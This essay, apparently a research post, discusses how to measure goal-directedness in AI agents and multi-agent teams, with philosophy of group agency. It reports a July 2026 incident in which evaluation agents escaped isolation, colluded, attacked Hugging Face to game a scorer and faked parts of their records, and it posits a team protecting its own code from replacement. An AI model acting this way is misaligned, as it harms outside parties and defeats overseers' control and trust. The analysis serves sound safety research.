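Three harder tasks involved building two towers of nearly equal height. In one of them, random actions replaced 20% of the model's actions, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should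 probably measure again, but the model continued without another measurement.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. No model performed perfectly on the task with random disruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. All these models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

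A team version would predict the team's return from its members' measured abilities and compare the actual return with that prediction. Suppose one agent measures the five blocks and another builds the tower. The first agent's measuring skill would again allow a tower of 17.2 cm, but the team's towers average 16.1 cm, which gives a score of 1.1/2.2, or 0.50. If a test then shows that the agents often garble the figures they pass on, so that even a fully committed pair could reach only 16.6 cm, the score rises to 1.1/1.6, or 0.69. Communication is one of a team's abilities, and an evaluator who doesn't test it will mistake poor communication for a lack of effort.

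The prediction also has to include the best way of combining the members' work. For example, the three voters who steered the cart were each right 80% of the time, but their majority vote was right 89.6% of the time. The committee scores 0.396/0.3, or 1.32, when measured against what one voter can do, but 1 when measured against what three such voters can do together. A team's score above 1 may therefore mean only that the researchers left the benefit of voting out of the prediction.

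Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task takes less goal-directedness than a large one, which could make teams harder to score. A model that measures carelessly as part of a big job may measure carefully when measuring is its only job. Dividing the work among several copies of the model could then raise the score above a single copy's, even though the copies have no goal that the single copy lacked.

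### Classifiers and internal states

An earlier approach doesn't require naming the goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera generate policies by several methods and train a classifier to identify which method produced a policy. Some policies are random. Others are nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward function. Some of these reward functions are *sparse*: they give rewards in only a few places, so a good policy has to plan ahead. A policy's score is the ratio of its probabilities under two of the methods. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

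Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, since goal-directed policies tended not to. They also tried a rough equivalent on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one or ten random tokens per solution. Given only the copies' internal activity, a classifier could put the three kinds in the right order, even for copies trained on a different set of problems.

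This shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but it falls well short of showing that the classifier can detect goals. A model trained on one token per solution isn't obviously more goal-directed than a model trained on all of them. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard likewise object that such methods depend on how one interprets the internal states.

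For a team, the classifier would learn to tell whether the members were trained separately or together for a shared reward. If it classified a team as trained together when it had not been, that team would deserve a closer look. However, the classifier might have learned to detect only a side effect of joint training, such as sending more messages.

Researchers can use internal activity more directly by decoding an agent's beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model had to move to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance. But it moved toward objects that only looked like goals. When the grid contained a useless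 key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

The researchers then trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was imprecise about walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on this map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement must be chance, since an open grid often has two best moves out of four. Editing the model's activity changed its choice of move only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so the probes may be detecting information that the model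 doesn't use in that form.

Probing each member of a team would improve on the separate-information model, which assumes that an agent knows whatever it has been sent, even though an agent can receive a message and fail to take it in. Probing requires access to every member's internal activity, which in practice means using openly available models or getting the developer's help. A written record of the agents' reasoning is easier to obtain, but it may leave out some of what they know.

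### A protocol for a team

Suppose three language-model agents, a writer, a tester and a reviewer, must decide whether a product will use their own module or an outside replacement, and they seem to be protecting their own code. Before looking at any behaviour, the measurer names two rival targets: whether the product uses the better module, and whether it uses the team's module.

The measurer then runs 100 trials, with the team's module better in half and the replacement better in the other half. This changes the payoff so that the two goals call for different choices. In half the trials of each kind, the replacement goes in unless the team objects, and in the rest, the team's module stays unless the team gives it up. A team that never intervenes will therefore end up with its own module only half the time.

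Suppose the team ends up with its own module in 96 of 100 trials, spread evenly over the four kinds. It gets the better module in 50 trials, so its score for that goal is 0. For keeping its own module, it scores 0.53 nats, or 0.76 when normalised. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the normalised score runs from about 0.54 to 0.88. The measurer has to treat each trial as one observation when calculating this interval, because the messages within a trial, of which there may be hundreds, respond to one another and so are not independent.

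Next, each agent makes the same decision alone, with the same information and the whole team's computing budget. If each agent also keeps the team's module 96% of the time, the team has added nothing. If each keeps it 60% of the time, the best member's normalised score is 0.03, which is too low to explain the team's 0.76.

To find that explanation, the measurer replaces the members one at a time. A stand-in that chooses at random shows whether a role matters at all. A fresh copy of the same model, doing the same job without access to its teammates' discussion, is more informative. If the team keeps its module just as often with this copy as the reviewer, the original reviewer's preference probably didn't come from the discussion, but if the rate drops to 60%, the discussion affects whether the team keeps the module.

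These comparisons require a log of what each agent read and wrote. They can also miss a goal that the group would still pursue after losing any one member because the others would make up for the loss. Replacing two members at a time would reveal some of these cases, but a company with two hundred agents would have 19,900 pairs to test.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised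 themselves and why they took part.

Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 were classified as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

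More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during this incident joined the attack. Compared with a coin flip, that is at least 0.37 nats per agent, or 196 nats in total. Joining is an action, so this high score measures only how alike the agents behaved, not how goal-directed the group was. Copies of one model often behave alike, and about 95% of the agents involved were such copies.

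A better target would be the number of the group's tasks that the scorer marks as passed. This is an outcome in the world, and the agents reasoned mostly about it. However, anyone choosing it now has already seen that reasoning, so they would need to test it on new runs.

Scoring the group for this target would also require knowing what the agents believed. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI never used such a check, and the agents could have passed much earlier. If so, their effort was largely wasted, though much of it made sense given what they believed.

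The capability-adjusted score can be undefined when a task is impossible by the permitted method. An agent that uses that method does no better at full ability than at random, so the formula divides zero by zero. To avoid this, the measurer would have to include the ability to cheat, which nobody had measured separately.

The strongest sign of a group goal is that some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Coordinators recruited agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to go through with risky experiments. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR also saw no sign of agents leaving shared work to others to focus on their own tasks, as self-interested agents might.

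But the agents often sacrificed little. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, and another agent called off its experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high. The behaviour also fits separate agents that each care somewhat about their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

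The agents' loss of interest is also hard to interpret. One important coordinator seemed to give up on the attack after finding no link between Hugging Face and the evaluation, which would make sense if access to Hugging Face was only a means to an end. Activity then fell sharply, but a large fraction of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Because these agents stopped running, there is often no final result to show whether an agent would have passed.

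METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, which it believes cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Scoring the group would require knowing what each agent knew at each decision, which these records show only roughly. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the records. There was so much material that METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

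The records also lack a comparison group, because OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had used the message board or taken part in the attack. Agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board would show what members do alone. This comparison would be imperfect, because the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

New experiments would be more informative, but METR couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted. Researchers could still run copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in a sealed environment, though it made up only about 5% of the agents. They could give some copies a solvable task and see whether those copies keep working for the others once they no longer need help themselves.

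## What a high score says about a group

Suppose that in new trials the team of coding agents again scores about 0.76 for keeping its own module, and no member scores close to that for the same goal. We might then say that the team *wants* to keep its code. Whether the score justifies this depends on what it takes for a group to want something, a question philosophers have long debated about companies, courts and states.

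### If prediction is enough

*Interpretationism* is the view that something has beliefs and desires if, and only if, we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing them to it. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a definition. In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applied the view to corporations and argued that they really do have beliefs and desires. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she defended social science explanations that rely on such states.

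This view is attractive because it holds groups to the same standard as people. We infer that a colleague wants a promotion when that assumption predicts what she does, without examining her brain. If we have the same kind of evidence about a team, it seems arbitrary to demand more. One could still accept the predictions and regard the team's goal as a convenient fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* concedes that false theories sometimes explain things well, but counts explanatory power as initial evidence that talk of group goals isn't simply false.

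Jørgensen and colleagues use a similar standard. They treat the group as a black box and ask only whether modelling it as a collective agent successfully predicts its behaviour. They add that this is practical, because researchers can use a model with five countries to answer questions such as how one country would react to another's new policy, when working out what every citizen would do might take too long.

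By this standard, the coding team's score is enough to say that it wants to keep its code, provided that the single-agent model also beats its rivals, and there is no further fact about whether it really does. Tollefsen herself asks for somewhat more in *Interpreting Organizations*, where she argues that an agent has a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. MEG doesn't test for such a point of view, and a group of thermostats could score well without deliberating.

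### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives a stricter account, building on List's earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. The account is functionalist, meaning that it defines these states by what they do rather than what they are made of, so brains, computers and organisations can all have them. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware.

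List treats being interpretable as an agent as evidence of agency, but not as the same thing. A high score would therefore support the claim that the team is an agent without proving it, and would support some of the three conditions better than others.

A high score most directly shows that a team can affect the outcome, because a team that can't scores 0.

A high score is weaker evidence about motivation. If something in the team encodes a goal, we would expect the team's behaviour to fit a utility function, but the score doesn't show where the goal is. A team that obeys a human manager's every instruction would score just as high for the manager's goal. The goal may also not be stored in any single place. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly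 representing it.

A score can also provide some evidence of representation. MEG's formula implies that if the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that scores 0.19 nats for cheese must make moves that carry at least 0.19 nats of information about where the cheese is. Something must therefore link the cheese's position to the mouse's move. But a weathervane also carries information about the wind, and few people would say that it has beliefs. A believer acts on a belief even when it is false, so a measurer could put a false report in the team's shared log and see whether the team acts on it, then changes course when someone corrects it. The agents in the July 2026 incident came close to passing such a test by accident when they spent days trying to evade a check that OpenAI apparently never used.

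Meeting all three conditions wouldn't make a team morally responsible for what it does, as List treats moral responsibility as requiring more. Meeting them also wouldn't excuse the people who designed, authorised or operated the team.

### When we can do without the group agent

List argues that we sometimes have to attribute agency to a group, such as a company, to explain its behaviour, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think the group really is an agent, just as physicists have a provisional reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists routinely model firms as single rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians on a street, or even workers who strike together, because the individuals' own agency explains what they do.

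Suppose all ten workers at a factory go on strike, and the factory closes only if all of them stay at home. Only one of the 1,024 combinations of choices closes the factory, so under the pooled model the group gets the maximum score of 6.93 nats, or 1 when normalised. But each worker also has a normalised score of 1 for closing the factory when the others' behaviour is held fixed. A measurer who requires the group to outscore every member would therefore agree with List about the strike, but one who looks only at the group's score would not.

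A Bayesian comparison between one agent and several comes closer to testing whether we need to treat the group as an agent. The ten lamp-following robots, for example, looked like one agent until the measurer considered that they might be copies of the same design.

In other cases, the group's view doesn't follow from its members' views in any simple way. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to add some code to a product, and all agree that it should be added if it is both correct and needed.

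| | Is it correct? | Is it needed? | Should it go in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team took the majority view on all three questions, it would contradict its own rule. To be consistent, it has to overrule the majority on at least one question. For example, it could vote only on the first two questions and apply the rule to the results. The team would then accept the code, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. List cites formal results showing that this problem is general, and that in extreme cases a group can hold views that none of its members share.

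Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* uses decisions of this kind to argue against group agents. Members often have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Reviewer B, who wants the code kept out, could falsely vote that it is incorrect. The team would then reject it as incorrect, even though two of the three reviewers believe it is correct. An observer who treated the team as one agent with all its members' knowledge would expect it to accept the code, while an observer who modelled three reviewers with their own aims could predict the rejection.

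This objection matters when members have their own reasons to care about the outcome. It may matter less for copies of one model with no stake in the decision, but a developer could create this incentive by giving agents competing assignments.

### Is the goal in the group or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any score could reveal a goal that belongs to the system itself. Besides their example of two mice, they rely on the problem of more detailed goals, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than just winning it. The same problem arises with the coding team, which may want to keep its own module or to keep whichever module its members know how to maintain. If these are the same module in every trial, both goals score 0.76. A new experiment could separate these two goals, but other pairs of goals would still coincide.

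Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. If so, the score measures how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system.

Goals with tied scores often lead to the same predictions in the conditions tested, so the choice between them makes no difference there. This is less reassuring to a safety team than to a scientist, because the safety team worries mainly about conditions that nobody has tested.

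Looking inside the system may not resolve the ambiguity. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the weights show no recognisable pattern. They acknowledge that the problem may have been the classifiers. The experiment also doesn't rule out finding goals in a network's activity.

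Their conclusion is milder than their paper's title. They don't object to using such scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The paper argues, more generally, that an observer can't judge whether a system has any of these four properties without first making a choice that the system doesn't dictate. For example, an observer could count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings, and could count a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C as having the goal of doing so. Together, the four choices make up a *reference frame*. Each choice has a counterpart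 in the scoring of groups, and each can change the result completely.

| What the observer chooses | Example | Score in one frame | Score in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary | Pursuit of real reward when someone swaps the rewards | 0 for the actor, with the critic frozen | 0.693 for actor and critic together |
| The causal variables | Two agents who turn their keys according to a coin, separate-information model | 1.386 with the coin in the graph | 0 without it |
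| Which goals count | A mouse that always turns left, with the cheese on either side | 0 for cheese | 0.693 for being on the left |
| Which changes should affect behaviour | A mouse that always goes left, scored for cheese | 0.693 if the cheese is always on the left | 0 if the measurer also tests it on the right |

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 km/h relative to the ground, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. This is a reply to the objection in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

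The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goal-directedness. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose one.

### What a shared frame can settle

A relative score can still be informative if the measurer fixes the frame in advance, states it and uses it for everything being compared. Suppose two teams face the same trials, with the same target, baseline and assumptions about information, and one scores 0.76 while the other scores 0.10. Apart from sampling error, the difference must come from the teams. The same reasoning applies to one team scored before and after retraining.

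This reply works less well for a group and its own members, because they can't share every part of a frame. The target, the baseline and the trials can stay the same, but the boundary has to change, because a member's teammates are outside its own boundary but inside the group's.

The reply fails when two reasonable frames give opposite rankings. For example, the normalised score of the three voters who steer a cart is higher than a single voter's if the measurer counts one move, but lower if they count three votes. Stating the frame makes both results reproducible, but doesn't show which result to use to judge whether the group is more goal-directed than its members.

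Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame. The measurer's purpose can help too. Someone who worries about where the cart goes has good reason to treat its move as the decision. But that reason depends on the person's concerns, and someone studying how the voters behave might reasonably choose the other frame. The choice matters much less if the ranking is the same in every frame that anyone has good reason to use.

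### Different goals at different levels

A group and its members can all score high for different goals. The working actor-critic pair scores 0.693 for real reward. The actor with a frozen critic scores 0 for real reward but the full 0.693 for the reward that the critic predicts.

A group's score and its members' scores don't reduce each other, because goal-directedness isn't a fixed quantity that the group and its members have to share. *Focus*, a blog post about measuring goal-directedness, makes the same point about a single system, which can score highly for several goals at once. When "one agent" and "several agents" predict the behaviour equally well, the evidence doesn't favour either description. Both may be useful, even though comparing them with Bayesian probabilities, which must add up to 1, seems to require picking one.

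People already talk this way about companies. An employee may work for a salary while the firm pursues profit, and neither fact is evidence against the other. List adds that members can disagree deeply about what their group should do and still form a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the idea that an individual mind is made up of smaller agents, in which case agency would not belong to any single level.

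### Losing to a stronger player

*Focus* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo playing AlphaZero, which is strictly better at the game. AlphaGo consistently loses, but it would be strange to say it has stopped trying to win.

If the target is winning, MEG gives AlphaGo the strange score of 0 against an opponent it can't beat, because a player who chose moves at random would also lose every game. Against a weaker opponent, it would score high. A more sensitive target, such as how long AlphaGo holds out, might reveal its effort. Teams can have the same problem, since one that tries hard at an impossible task may achieve no more than one that doesn't try.

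The post proposes measuring how close a system's policy is to those that reinforcement learning would produce by rewarding the goal. These include the policies of half-trained learners, so a poor player can still count as fully focused on winning. It is hard to decide how much training to require. If none were required, any policy could be the starting point, so every system would count as focused on every goal. A reader also objected that a robot devoted to fetching bananas would be fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". MEG usually gives easier goals lower scores, but it would barely distinguish these two goals either, because random moves almost never win at chess.

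A high score is also not a sign of skill. A mouse that always finds the cheese in a two-way maze gets the highest possible score, even though the task is easy. If one objection is enough to keep the coding team's module in the product, a high score doesn't show that the team could protect its code from an engineer determined to remove it.

A low score is evidence against a goal, but often weak evidence. As a made-up example, suppose we initially give a 20% chance that a team has a certain goal. If 90% of teams without the goal and 30% of teams with it would score low, a low score lowers that chance only to about 8%. Teams with the goal might score low because the task is too hard, they communicate poorly, or they suspect a test and hold back. If the measurer could reduce the 30% to 5%, perhaps by using easier tasks and more sensitive targets, a low score would lower the chance to about 1%.
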